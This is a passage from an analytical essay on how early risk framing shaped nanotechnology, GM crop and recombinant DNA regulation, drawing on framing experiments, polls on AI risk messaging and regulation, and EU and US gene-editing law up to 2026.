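In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues tested the asbestos comparison by injecting nanotubes into the abdomens of mice. They chose the abdomen because its lining resembles that of the chest, where asbestos causes a fatal cancer. Within a week, long straight nanotubes had caused the same kind of inflammation and granulomas as long asbestos fibres, while short or tangled ones had not. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic and found too little evidence to classify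 the others. The asbestos comparison therefore suited some nanotubes but not nanoparticles in general.

### The 2004 report

The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published their study in July 2004. The working group included a specialist in occupational lung disease, the head of the National Consumer Council and the environmentalist Jonathon Porritt, as well as engineers and physicists. The group set self-replicating machines aside and concluded that nearly all the health concerns were about manufactured particles and tubes that are free to move, as in a powder or a cream. It considered particles fixed inside a tennis racket or a car bumper unlikely to escape during use.

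Free particles deserved separate tests partly because of their surface area. For a sphere of diameter *d*, the ratio of surface to volume is 6/*d*. A gram of particles 50 nanometres wide therefore has 100 times the surface area of a gram of the same substance in particles 5,000 nanometres wide. Chemical reactions happen at the surface, so a safety test on the coarse powder may not apply to the fine one.

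The academies rejected a moratorium, but some of their 21 recommendations were strict. They said that factories and laboratories should treat free nanoparticles as hazardous, and that nobody should use them to clean up polluted groundwater until research showed that the benefits outweighed the risks. The table shows what happened to three other proposals.

| Recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|
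| A British research centre on toxicity and exposure, at £5–6 million a year for ten years | The government declined to set one up. In 2007 its own science advisers found it had spent about £600,000 a year on such research |
| Treat nanoparticle forms of existing chemicals as new chemicals | The EU did not, but since 2020 companies registering a chemical must give separate information on its nanoforms |
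| Safety assessment and labelling of nanoparticles in consumer products | Since 2013 EU cosmetics labels have had to include the word "nano" after the ingredient, and companies must notify the Commission before sale |

### Money, panels and a definition

The United States spent much more than Britain on safety research, but this was still a small part of its nanotechnology budget. In 2006 federal agencies reported spending $37.7 million on research into health and environmental risks, about 3% of the $1.3 billion total. The Government Accountability Office checked 119 of these projects and found that 22 were not mainly about risk. The share grew later but stayed below a tenth. Framing the risk as particle toxicity led governments to fund toxicology, but their main priority was still to develop the technology.

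Congress had required a research programme on ethical, legal, environmental and other social concerns in the same 2003 act that dropped the study of molecular manufacturing. The large research centres had to work on these concerns too. Those listed in the act included artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity". The act also called for regular public discussions, through citizens' panels and similar events.

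The political theorist Langdon Winner had proposed the citizens' panels at the April hearing. Winner (2003) recalls being the only witness to question whether nanotechnology deserved support compared with other national needs. Congress adopted the panels but ignored that question. Fear of another GM dispute was probably not the only reason for the research programme, since the Human Genome Project had already set aside part of its budget for ethics. The programme's funding created a new academic field. Mody (2008), in *The larger world of nano*, writes that research on nanotechnology's social issues barely existed before 2003 but had its own journal and professional society five years later.

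Most public engagement exercises were tiny. In 2005 about twenty residents of Halifax, in Yorkshire, questioned scientists over several weeks as a "NanoJury". In 2008 an American forum brought together 74 people at six sites. The French government was more ambitious and planned 17 public meetings for the winter of 2009 to 2010. Protesters who thought the decisions had already been made shouted down several of them, and the organisers had to cancel or restrict others.

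Europe's most lasting product was a definition of nanomaterials, which the European Commission recommended in 2011 and revised in 2022. Under the revised version, a nanomaterial consists of solid particles, at least half of which, by number, measure 1 to 100 nanometres in at least one external dimension. Tubes and sheets less than 1 nanometre thick also count, but materials with little surface area for their volume do not.

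Counting particles gives very different results from weighing them. Suppose a powder has 60 particles 50 nanometres wide for every 40 that are 500 nanometres wide. It is a nanomaterial because 60% of its particles are small enough. But each large particle is ten times as wide and therefore 1,000 times as heavy, so the small ones make up only 0.15% of the weight. If the manufacturer filtered out half of the small particles, the powder would lose less than a thousandth of its weight, but the small particles would fall to 30 out of 70, or 43%, and it would no longer be a nanomaterial.

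The Commission has stressed that meeting the definition does not make a material dangerous. A material that falls outside the definition may still be unsafe. In 2022 the EU banned titanium dioxide as a food colouring because its food safety authority could no longer rule out damage to DNA. Usually no more than half of the colouring's particles are nanoscale, so it often would not have met the definition.

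The definition is also only a recommendation, and it binds companies only where a particular law adopts it. EU chemicals law uses a version of it, while the laws on cosmetics and food have their own definitions. In 2024 the Commission tried to align the novel foods definition with the recommendation, but the European Parliament blocked the change. By 2026 Europe therefore had several legal definitions of "nanomaterial", all based on roughly the same size range. The United States has no general regulatory definition. The EPA treats carbon nanotubes as new chemicals, but it usually treats a nanoscale version of a listed chemical as the same chemical.

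### The backlash that did not come

In January 2003 the ETC Group predicted that nanotechnology would attract more controversy than biotechnology by 2005. Promoters kept worrying for years. In April 2008 the director of the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a Washington research group, told senators that people might not trust the technology enough for it to deliver its benefits.

Apart from the French protests and a few bombs that extremists sent to researchers, there was very little public backlash against nanotechnology. In 2006 about a hundred Germans reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano. The manufacturer withdrew it, and investigators concluded that it probably contained no nanoparticles. Shoppers did not turn against other nanotechnology products, although the folk theory would have predicted that they would.

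The simplest explanation is that few people noticed nanotechnology. In the survey for the 2004 British study, 29% of people said they had heard of it and 19% could offer any definition. In American polls, 42% had heard nothing at all about it in 2006, and 49% in 2008. A European survey in 2010 found that 46% had heard of nanotechnology, compared with 84% for GM food. Nerlich points out that synthetic biology, the design of new organisms from standard genetic parts, attracted no public debate either. Scientists had treated the GM food controversy as typical, but it may have been an exception.

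Public ignorance doesn't explain why nobody succeeded in alarming people about nanotechnology. In the GM dispute, according to Kearnes and colleagues, Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth were slow to develop campaigns and mostly responded to unease that already existed. Campaigners may be able to amplify public unease but not easily create it, and the ETC Group had little unease about nanotechnology to amplify.

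Rip's explanation, that the fear was mistaken from the start, also fits the surveys. Among British respondents who could define nanotechnology in 2004, 68% expected it to improve life and 4% to make it worse. They made up only a fifth of the sample and were probably keener on science than the rest, so we can't infer from their optimism how everyone would have reacted to better information.

Products mattered too, because most people encountered nanotechnology in things they didn't have to eat, such as clearer sunscreen, lighter tennis rackets and stain-resistant trousers. These products had little in common that a shopper could boycott. But nanotechnology's low profile was partly deliberate. Some companies removed "nano" from their labels or dropped products, and food companies, which remembered GM soya, were particularly cautious. The fear of a backlash may have kept the products most likely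 to cause one off the shelves, which makes it hard to prove that the fear was mistaken.

Andrew Maynard, former chief science adviser to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, and a colleague argue in The Conversation that nanotechnology avoided the fate of GM crops largely because it brought in people from outside the field, and they recommend the same approach for AI. This is a weak explanation for the public's calm, because a few hundred people on citizens' panels can't have reassured whole countries, and the largest public engagement exercise, in France, gave opponents publicity.

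Engagement may have had more effect on organisations. From October 2004, an international council based at Rice brought companies such as DuPont and L'Oréal together with campaign groups and regulators to discuss particle safety. In 2007, DuPont and the campaign group Environmental Defense published a joint method for assessing nanomaterials. Campaigners have less reason to call for a boycott if they can get a hazard tested. Maynard helped to build this system and so is not a neutral judge of it, but critics of GM crops had been offered much less at a similar stage.

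### Purpose and ownership

Critics complain that all this activity addressed only the safety of particles. The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering had expected public concern to focus on who controls nanotechnologies and who benefits from them, yet none of their 21 recommendations dealt with patents or ownership. They proposed restrictions on particles, but only research and public dialogue on social issues. According to GMWatch (2004), the ETC Group warned in late 2004 that concentrating only on health and safety would be a mistake. Kearnes and colleagues accept that toxicity matters, but want governments to discuss it as part of a wider debate about what the technology is for.

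This is a fair description of what governments did. They funded toxicologists and gave regulators a definition, but never officially answered Winner's question about national needs. It is less clear that the particle frame was responsible. Governments had committed to nanotechnology for economic reasons before anyone worried much about particles, and they would probably have avoided the question under any frame.

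Officials discussed nanotechnology mostly in terms of safety, much as they had with GM crops, but the public did not revolt. This also counts against the argument that GM crops provoked a revolt because officials would discuss only safety. Leaving out questions of purpose and ownership may be unfair to people who care about them, but it does not seem to be enough to cause a backlash.

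## How much framing changes public attitudes, and for how long

Researchers can test framing by describing a technology differently to randomly chosen groups of people and comparing their answers, although they can't rerun the 1996 introduction of GM food to Europe with a different description. In the best-known framing experiment, the disease problem described earlier, a change of wording moved opinion by 50 percentage points. That figure is a poor guide to the effect of risk frames, because both versions of the problem described the same outcome. Psychologists call this equivalency framing. *All Plant Breeding Technologies Are Equal, but Some Are More Equal* gives the example of a food described as either "2% sugar" or "98% sugar-free". Risk frames mostly work by emphasizing some considerations over others, which usually has a much smaller effect.

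### Experiments on nanotechnology

Nanotechnology suited these experiments because so few people had heard of it. In 2004 Michael Cobb, an American political scientist, ran an experiment within a telephone survey of 1,536 adults, each of whom heard one of ten descriptions. Some descriptions named particular benefits or dangers, such as effects on health, while others made general claims about the merits of science. *Framing Effects on Public Opinion about Nanotechnology* (Cobb, 2005) reports consistent but not especially large effects. A review written for science museums, *Nanotechnology and the Public* (Flagg, 2005), puts the largest change in attitudes at about 10%. About half of the people who heard about health benefits thought nanotechnology's benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 40% in the survey as a whole. Naming specific risks made people warier, but a negative description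 that named none had no effect.

The same survey suggests that grey goo, which had so worried officials and chemists, had made little impression on most Americans, or at least worried them less than tiny surveillance devices did. When respondents chose the most important of five risks to avoid, loss of privacy came first, with 32%, and the uncontrollable spread of nano-robots came last. This was four years after Bill Joy's essay and two years after *Prey*.

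People may judge a new technology's risks more by who profits than by what it is for. In *Framing effects on risk perception of nanotechnology*, Schütz and Wiedemann (2008) gave 194 people in Innsbruck, mostly students, one of six short texts. Each text described health, economic or environmental benefits and named either multinationals or small companies as the beneficiaries. The type of company significantly affected how people rated the risks, but the type of benefit did not. Schütz and Wiedemann suggest that people who know nothing about a technology judge it by something more familiar. The result fits the complaints about corporate control of GM food, although the sample was small and far from typical.

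In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008), Braman, Kahan and colleagues tested whether people respond to the same information in the same way. In December 2006 they surveyed about 1,850 Americans. Around 1,500 read only a neutral definition of nanotechnology, and the other 350 also read one paragraph on its benefits and one on its risks. The extra information barely changed the average opinion. On a four-point scale where higher scores favour the benefits, the average was 2.65 among those who read it and 2.66 among those who didn't.

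That average combined opposite shifts in two groups. People who were comfortable with social hierarchy and free markets scored 2.65 without the information and 2.81 with it. People who preferred equality and collective responsibility scored 2.73 without it and 2.57 with it. The groups' scores were close without the information, and reading two balanced paragraphs moved them apart. The evidence is not very strong, because dividing 350 people into four cultural types leaves fewer than a hundred in each on average. But a review, *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology*, describes a similar pattern in another American survey from 2006. After reading basic facts, men, Republicans and people with more than a high school education were more likely than others to move from "don't know" to thinking that the benefits outweighed the risks.

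Kahan's team also explained why people who know about nanotechnology tend to like it. Among those who had heard at least something about it, 81% thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But the better-informed group also worried less about mad cow disease, nuclear power and private gun ownership, and reading about nanotechnology is very unlikely to have changed their views on guns. They probably worried less about such risks before they heard of nanotechnology. This may also explain the optimism of the few British respondents who could define nanotechnology in 2004.

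### How effects fade and cancel

Most of these researchers asked their questions within minutes of giving the message. To study later effects, Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave people arguments about the Patriot Act, an American security law, and about a plan to limit urban growth, and varied the time between opposing arguments (*Dynamic Public Opinion*, 2010). The arguments largely cancelled each other out when people received them together. When they came days or weeks apart, most people followed the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who considered the information carefully as it arrived had more stable opinions and gave more weight to what they had heard first.

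Suppose a message raises opposition to a technology by 10 percentage points, and the effect halves every week. After *t* weeks, the effect is 10 × (1/2)^*t* percentage points. The table compares a single message with one that campaigners repeat every week, assuming that the effects add together.

| Weeks since first message | Effect of one message | Effect if repeated weekly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
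| 1 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 18.75 |
| 4 | about 0.6 | about 19.4 |

The effect of the single message has almost disappeared after a month, while that of the repeated one approaches a limit of 20 points. An equally strong opposing message would cancel the single message if both arrived at the start. If the opposing message arrived in week three, only 1.25 points of the first effect would remain, so opinion would end up 8.75 points on the other side of where it started.

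A legal definition, by contrast, doesn't fade with time. In 2018 the Court of Justice of the European Union was still interpreting the definition of a genetically modified organism that ministers had adopted in 1990, in its 2001 version. A brief change in opinion could therefore, in principle, have a permanent effect. If a message raised support for a ban from 45% to 55%, a referendum the next day would pass it, and the ban would remain after support had fallen back. But ordinary legislation is much slower. European institutions were already discussing drafts of the GM directive in 1988, so the effect of any single message on the public would have vanished long before ministers voted. Somebody normally has to keep repeating a frame for it to get into law through public opinion.

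An early frame could also outlast its direct effect by changing how people interpret later evidence. Druckman and Toby Bolsen tested this with carbon nanotubes and GM food in *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions about Emergent Technologies* (2011). They found that adding facts to an argument did little to make it more persuasive, and that once people had formed a clear opinion, they interpreted new facts to fit it. An inconclusive toxicity study might reassure someone who first heard that nanotubes would make energy cheaper, but worry someone who first heard about lung damage.

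This is probably the best psychological argument that early frames last, but it applies only to people who have a clear opinion to defend. Few people had a clear opinion about nanotechnology. Among those Kahan's team surveyed without giving them extra information, more than 80% had heard little or nothing about it, yet only 11% were unsure whether its benefits outweighed its risks. Most of the others must have formed their opinion on the spot, and could presumably have changed it just as easily.

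Hearing about risks early doesn't necessarily turn people against a technology. In a later survey that NC State describes, Cobb found that people who already knew something about using nanotechnology for human enhancement supported it more when they heard about both its risks and its benefits. People who had never heard of nanotechnology became slightly less supportive.

### Why doubts about GM food lasted

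European support for GM food has fluctuated, though people often cite European attitudes as proof that a bad first impression lasts. In the EU's Eurobarometer surveys, support fell sharply in most member states between 1996 and 1999, recovered somewhat in several of them by 2002, and then declined again. In 2010 opponents outnumbered supporters by about three to one, and 70% of Europeans called GM food fundamentally unnatural.

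In 2010, 66% of Europeans said they were worried about GM organisms in food. In 2019, only 27% chose GM ingredients from a list of possible concerns about food. We can't tell from these figures how much attitudes changed, because the questions were different and it is easier to admit to a worry than to rank it among your main ones. The name of the technology also affects the answers, since people respond more favourably to "biotechnology" than to "genetic engineering".

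Americans had doubts too. The Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology found that opposition to GM food fell from 58% in 2001 to 46% in 2006, but support stayed at about 27%. In 2018, 49% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that GM food was worse for people's health than other food, up from 39% in 2016. Yet their government had treated GM crops much like other products since 1986 and enforced no national labelling rule until 2022. If official framing determined public attitudes, Americans should have been much less worried. The two publics' attitudes seem to have differed less than the food they could buy.

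The first message people heard probably explains little of the European opposition to GM food, since British shoppers were initially willing to buy labelled GM tomato purée. European opinion moved most in the late 1990s, when the soya shipments, the aftermath of mad cow disease and the campaigns came within a few years of each other. This suggests that events and repeated messages mattered more, although surveys alone can't separate their effects.

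Labels may not have done much to keep Europeans opposed to GM food. In *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (2018), Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk found that opposition in Vermont fell by 19% relative to the rest of the United States after the state briefly required labels in 2016. Perhaps people worry less about something they can choose to avoid. This is limited evidence, because Vermont is small and a federal law soon replaced its rule. But labels also can't have reminded Europeans of the danger very often, because supermarkets had removed most of the products that would have needed one.

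People may also remember no message at all and simply find the idea of modified food unpleasant each time a pollster mentions it. In a mail survey described in *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology*, respondents found food with a health benefit from nanotechnology less attractive than unmodified food. Few of them could have heard a campaign against such food. A similar intuition would explain why many Americans disliked GM food despite decades of official reassurance. Such attitudes would look stable in a long series of surveys even if the effect of every message had faded within weeks.

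### Messages about AI

Critics have argued that warnings about human extinction from AI distract the public from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

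The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not reduce concern about present harms. That concern rose by 0.18 points in the first study, though the effect was weaker and less certain in the third. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from present harms came in the second study, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not appear in the third and largest study. After reading about extinction, people still thought AI more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

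This is good evidence that extinction warnings don't distract individuals from other dangers. But survey respondents can rate every danger highly, while legislators and funding agencies have to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly notes that the result leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Extinction warnings could take up space on an official agenda without changing what anyone thinks about biased algorithms.

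Other experiments suggest that messages change beliefs about AI more easily than they change what people want done about it. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans short texts about AI's effect on the environment. On a scale from −100 to 100, a text about energy savings made people's view of that effect 21 points more favourable, and a text about electricity use made it 29 points less favourable. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, measured on a scale of the same length, fell by about 4 points after the first text and rose by about 5 after the second. The 4-point fall could easily be due to chance. Whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference.

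Getting people to act is harder than changing their attitudes. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an invented political statement predicting that AI and automation would destroy jobs, which raised demand for government intervention by 6.7 percentage points from a base of 64%. An optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6 points. However, the optimistic statement and a balanced one reduced people's willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points, and politicising the subject did not increase mobilisation overall. About 43% of all participants said they would sign one of the petitions on offer, but only about 3% did.

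Extinction may be an especially poor theme for a campaign. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. The test had a practical purpose: two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to engage the public on AI risk, one for the campaigning agency Blue State and one for the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They believe extinction is a real danger and had no obvious reason to want that theme to fail, which makes the result more credible.

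Trippenbach and colleagues' explanations are less certain. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect an AI takeover to anything in their own lives. The first two should also have prevented mass campaigns against nuclear weapons. They reply that in 1983, when the television film *The Day After* showed a nuclear war, many viewers had lived through the bombing of cities. If that explains the difference, their argument depends mostly on personal experience, and a serious accident involving AI could make extinction a much more effective theme.

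### Polls on regulating AI

Polls seem to contradict the message test, but someone can sincerely think that losing control of AI would be terrible and still never write to a politician about it. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 84% of American likely voters agreed in June 2026 that the risk of losing control of AI was serious and that Congress should make sure someone addressed it. The AI Policy Institute, which favours AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 people online. Agreeing with a statement takes little effort, though, and people tend to agree with statements in polls. When the Seismic Foundation asked people in five countries to compare AI with war, climate change or unemployment, they ranked AI as less important.

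Support for federal oversight depended on which version of it the institute described. Mandatory standards were the most popular, with 78% in favour, while 59% wanted the government to test the most capable models for threats to national security. The higher figure came from a question that made the standards look attractive. Respondents chose between standards that would stop people from using AI to make biological weapons and no regulation at all, with users responsible for any illegal activity.

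The alternatives offered in a question changed people's answers more than most of the experimental messages did. In the survey, 63% chose to ban AI more powerful than today's when the alternative was not regulating it, but only 21% did when the alternative was mandatory standards. For local data centres, 57% wanted a ban when the alternative was to allow them with no AI rules, but 38% did when the alternative was to allow them with safeguards. Both questions described the data-centre ban identically. Leaving out the intermediate option is an omission of the kind Entman described. A campaigner who persuades journalists to treat a ban and no regulation as the only options may gain more than one who makes the danger sound worse.

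In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used a method that depends less on a single choice of words. They surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents first read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks in the workplace, policing or war. They then chose between two invented proposals at a time, which differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first, about four times the effect of either other feature. The preference was weaker in India, and in China it was too small to distinguish from chance.

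In both surveys, most people wanted AI regulated and put safety ahead of speed. We can't tell from either survey whether warnings produced that view. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people who thought AI was risky favored safety more strongly, but they may have been cautious about technology in general, like the people in Kahan's experiment who reacted negatively to balanced information.

### From weeks to decades

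The first large shipments of GM soya reached Europe about thirty years ago. No researcher has randomly given people a first description of a technology and followed them for that long, and doing so would be almost impossible because other messages would soon reach everyone. Even in short experiments, the control groups have usually heard something already. By 2024 many of Hoes and Gilardi's participants must have seen warnings about extinction, so the experiment measured the effect of five more headlines. If the first warnings in 2023 had a large and lasting effect, it would already have been present in both groups, and comparing them would not have revealed it.

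Experiments also give people messages they might not have chosen to read. Outside the laboratory, people who distrust business can follow campaigners who share their view and hear the same frame for years, while others avoid it. Kahan's team expected this self-selection to divide people more than the two paragraphs in their experiment had. A short experiment could therefore underestimate how long a frame lasts among a committed minority, even if it correctly measures how quickly most people forget it.

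That minority could include the people who write the rules, such as the NIH committee members who had attended Asilomar. They thought hard about the subject and formed definite opinions, the same habits that made early messages last in Chong and Druckman's experiments. A survey of the general public would include almost nobody like them.

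## How early frames have been undone

The NIH relaxed most of the rules in its Guidelines within six years, and many of the scientists behind them urged it to do so. This is not what we would expect if people who think hard about a subject tend to keep their first opinion of it. European lawmakers took until 2026 to exempt any large group of plants from the GM rules of 1990. In the United States, a court has cancelled the main reform of the crop rules.

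### How the NIH relaxed its rules

The NIH had always planned to lower its containment levels as evidence came in, and much of the evidence concerned *E. coli* K-12, the usual laboratory strain. In June 1977 about 50 scientists, including specialists in gut infections, met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to discuss whether K-12 could cause an epidemic. Researchers had given K-12 genes that help other strains cause disease, and it had still not become an effective pathogen. The chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, told the NIH that the participants agreed a laboratory accident would not turn K-12 into an epidemic strain. Several participants then wrote to say that they had reached no agreement about another danger, that K-12 might pass its new DNA to hardier bacteria.

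Tumour viruses were a separate worry. In January 1978 virologists met at Ascot, England, and concluded that E. coli K-12 carrying a virus's DNA was no more dangerous than the virus itself, and usually less so.

Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe of the NIH led a direct test of this, using polyoma, a virus that infects mice so easily that even a tiny dose leaves detectable antibodies. In a P4 laboratory, their team put polyoma DNA into K-12, then gave the live bacteria to mice by mouth or injection. The mice did not become infected. In related experiments, the team used a bacterial virus to carry the DNA. Some versions with two copies of the polyoma DNA, joined end to end, did infect mice after injection, though far less readily than polyoma itself. When the results appeared in 1979, the biologists Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon objected that the experiments had revealed a new route of infection.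 Their objection had merit, but the route was much less efficient than the natural one, and most scientists found the results reassuring.

Meanwhile, Congress had nearly taken regulation of the research away from the NIH. Members introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977, mainly because private companies could ignore the Guidelines. Senator Kennedy wanted a national commission, with a majority of members from outside the research, to regulate the work, while Representative Paul Rogers wanted the health department to do it. Universities and scientific societies lobbied against the stricter proposals, citing the Falmouth meeting and an experiment by Stanley Cohen's laboratory which suggested that bacteria could join DNA from different species on their own. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill that autumn, and neither house voted on any of the others. Private companies could therefore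 still ignore the Guidelines, but the NIH could now change the rules without asking Congress.

The NIH relaxed its Guidelines on recombinant DNA research in stages. From January 1979 it exempted several classes of experiment and lowered the containment level for many others. A year later, most experiments with the *E. coli* strain K-12 needed only P1, the lowest level. In 1981 David Baltimore, who had opened the Asilomar conference, and the biologist Allan Campbell proposed making the Guidelines voluntary. The advisory committee refused, partly because towns or Congress might then have written their own rules. But in April 1982 the NIH replaced its remaining bans with a requirement for special approval.

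Commercial pressure may partly explain why the rules were loosened. Yi finds that by the late 1970s people were arguing less about biosafety and more about patents and regulation's effect on scientific competition. Commercial pressure and the new evidence both favoured looser rules, so their effects are hard to separate. However, the NIH kept strict conditions for dangerous pathogens and powerful toxins, which the reassuring results on K-12 didn't cover. This suggests that the evidence at least influenced where the NIH stopped loosening the rules.

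The NIH had lowered its estimate of the hazard but kept the same frame. Researchers still had to ask which organism might escape and how to contain it, and the Guidelines still did not cover ownership or profit.

The advisory committee lasted much longer than the strict rules. With less laboratory work to review, it took up human gene therapy in the 1980s. In 1997 it lost its power to approve trials but kept reviewing some of them in public. By 2019 that role largely duplicated the work of the FDA and local committees. The NIH ended it that year, renamed the committee and gave it the broader task of advising on emerging technologies.

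### Gene editing and the European category

In 2012 biologists described CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. The cell then alters the sequence as it repairs the cut. A plant breeder can use CRISPR to change a single letter of a gene and leave no foreign DNA behind. Nobody could do this when ministers adopted the 1990 directive, and it was unclear whether such plants counted as GM or came under the exemption for mutagenesis.

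The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in July 2018, in a case brought by the French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and other groups. The judges relied on the recital about techniques with a "long safety record" and ruled that the exemption did not cover methods that had appeared or mostly developed since the 2001 directive. Wheat with a single edited DNA letter therefore needed the same approval as any other GM wheat, while plants bred from seeds soaked in a mutagenic chemical remained exempt.

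The campaigners' victory started the process that weakened the law. In November 2019 the member states asked the Commission for a study in light of the ruling. The Commission reported in 2021 that the GM rules were unsuitable for some of the new plants. One reason, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), was that no laboratory test can tell an edited plant from a conventional one with the same DNA. A supermarket that promised GM-free food therefore couldn't test for such plants.

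Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026), an article by two legal scholars, argues that politicians also began to discuss consumer acceptance in terms of sustainability benefits. The Commission did present its July 2023 proposal as part of a package for greener farming. But member states had asked for the study because of the court ruling, so the sustainability framing probably did more to win votes for the reform than to start it.

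Parliament and the member states then spent much of their time arguing about patents, one of the subjects that the Asilomar organisers had left out. Negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2025, described in *New Breeding Techniques for Plants* (2026), a statement from the DFG, Germany's main research funder. The Council of the European Union approved the text in April 2026, though six countries voted against it and three, including Germany, abstained. Parliament adopted it on 17 June. The regulation came into force on 16 July 2026, but the European Commission says it will apply only from 17 July 2028, and the old rules cover edited plants until then.

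The regulation covers plants made by targeted mutagenesis, which changes DNA at a chosen place, and by cisgenesis, which inserts DNA from a plant that breeders could have crossed with the crop. Category 1 is for plants that conventional breeding could also have produced. Each insertion or substitution may be at most 20 DNA letters long, unless the DNA comes from such a related plant, but a deletion can be any length. Targeted mutagenesis may make no more than three changes in the part of a gene that codes for a protein. The whole plant may have up to 20 changes per copy of its genome, so a plant with two copies could have 40. Officials check that a plant meets these criteria but do not assess its risk, and the plant is then exempt from the GM rules. Other plants made by these methods go into category 2 and still need authorisation.

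The herbicide-tolerant flax described earlier shows how much of the old category remains.

| Plant | EU rules since the 2018 ruling | EU rules from July 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Flax with a herbicide-tolerance gene from *Arabidopsis* | Authorisation and GM label | No change |
| Flax with a one-letter change for herbicide tolerance, made with a mutagenic chemical | Exempt | No change |
| Flax with the same one-letter change, made by gene editing | Authorisation and GM label | Category 2: authorisation and GM label |
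| Flax with a one-letter change for disease resistance, made by gene editing | Authorisation and GM label | Category 1: label on the seed only |

The second and third plants could have the same useful mutation, but only the edited one needs authorisation, because lawmakers excluded from category 1 any edited plant designed to tolerate herbicides. Their reason was that such crops can lead to resistant weeds and heavier spraying "regardless of the breeding technique". That is a good reason to regulate all herbicide-tolerant crops rather than only the edited ones.

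Lawmakers also kept the 2001 definition of a genetically modified organism, as the French campaign group Inf'OGM points out. A category 1 plant is still legally a GMO, but the GMO rules don't apply to it. Plants with genes from species they could not be crossed with remain fully under those rules. Organic farmers may not use either category. Governments can still ban growing category 2 plants, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) reports that the reform doesn't make it easier to bring edited farm animals or microbes to market.

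The argument has returned to the courts. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that in September 2026 the EU's judicial website published two challenges to the regulation, one from the Slovak government and one from a group led by organic plant breeders.

### The American reform that a court set aside

American officials had been trying for even longer to stop using the method of modification to decide which plants to regulate. The Department of Agriculture's rules for plants engineered with plant-pest DNA dated from 1987. The department replaced them in May 2020 after nearly 15 years of proposals, according to Daily Intake's *Federal Court Vacates APHIS GMO Movement Rule* (2025). Under the new rule, officials looked mainly at whether a plant's traits could make it a pest risk, and they exempted plants with certain simple changes that a conventional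 breeder could have made.

On 2 December 2024, a federal court in California set aside the whole rule in a case brought by the National Family Farm Coalition and other groups. It held that the department had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make and justify their rules. The court did not find that the exempted crops were dangerous.

The older rules took effect again the same day, although decisions already made under the 2020 rule remain valid (Federal Register, 2025). The department restarted the old procedures one by one, finishing with petitions in March 2025 (APHIS, *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*). These procedures still applied in March 2026, while the department considered what to do next (Congressional Research Service, *USDA’s Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology*, 2026). That November it asked for public comments on a petition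 to free an engineered maize from regulation (Bergeson, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*, 2026). The developers of the GM flax used the same procedure in 1998.

The return of the old trigger makes only some plants harder to sell. An engineered organism with no plant-pest DNA can fall outside the rules, as the GM bluegrass did in 2011 and a mushroom edited to brown more slowly did in 2016. The change matters more to a company that uses a plant-pest bacterium to insert genes, because it must petition even if officials know the trait well.

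England loosened its rules on gene-edited plants after leaving the EU and has had similar trouble. *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing* (Case, 2026) reports that a legal challenge to the new rules was due back in the High Court in November 2026. Courts can therefore protect an old category that a government wants to abandon.

### Four conditions that help a frame to last

These cases and molecular manufacturing suggest four conditions that make an early frame more likely to persist. The conditions are based on very few examples, and each has a counterexample.

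A frame seems to last longer if it is in a statute, especially if other laws rely on its definition. The EU's law on organic farming and the new regulation both refer to the definition in the 2001 directive, so lawmakers who wanted to change it would have to consider the effect on each. The NIH's containment levels, by contrast, appeared only in the agency's own guidelines. But a mention in a statute is not enough to make a frame last. Congress named self-replicating machines in the nanotechnology act of 2003, and officials soon lost interest in them. The act required only a one-off study, so nobody had to keep applying the idea.

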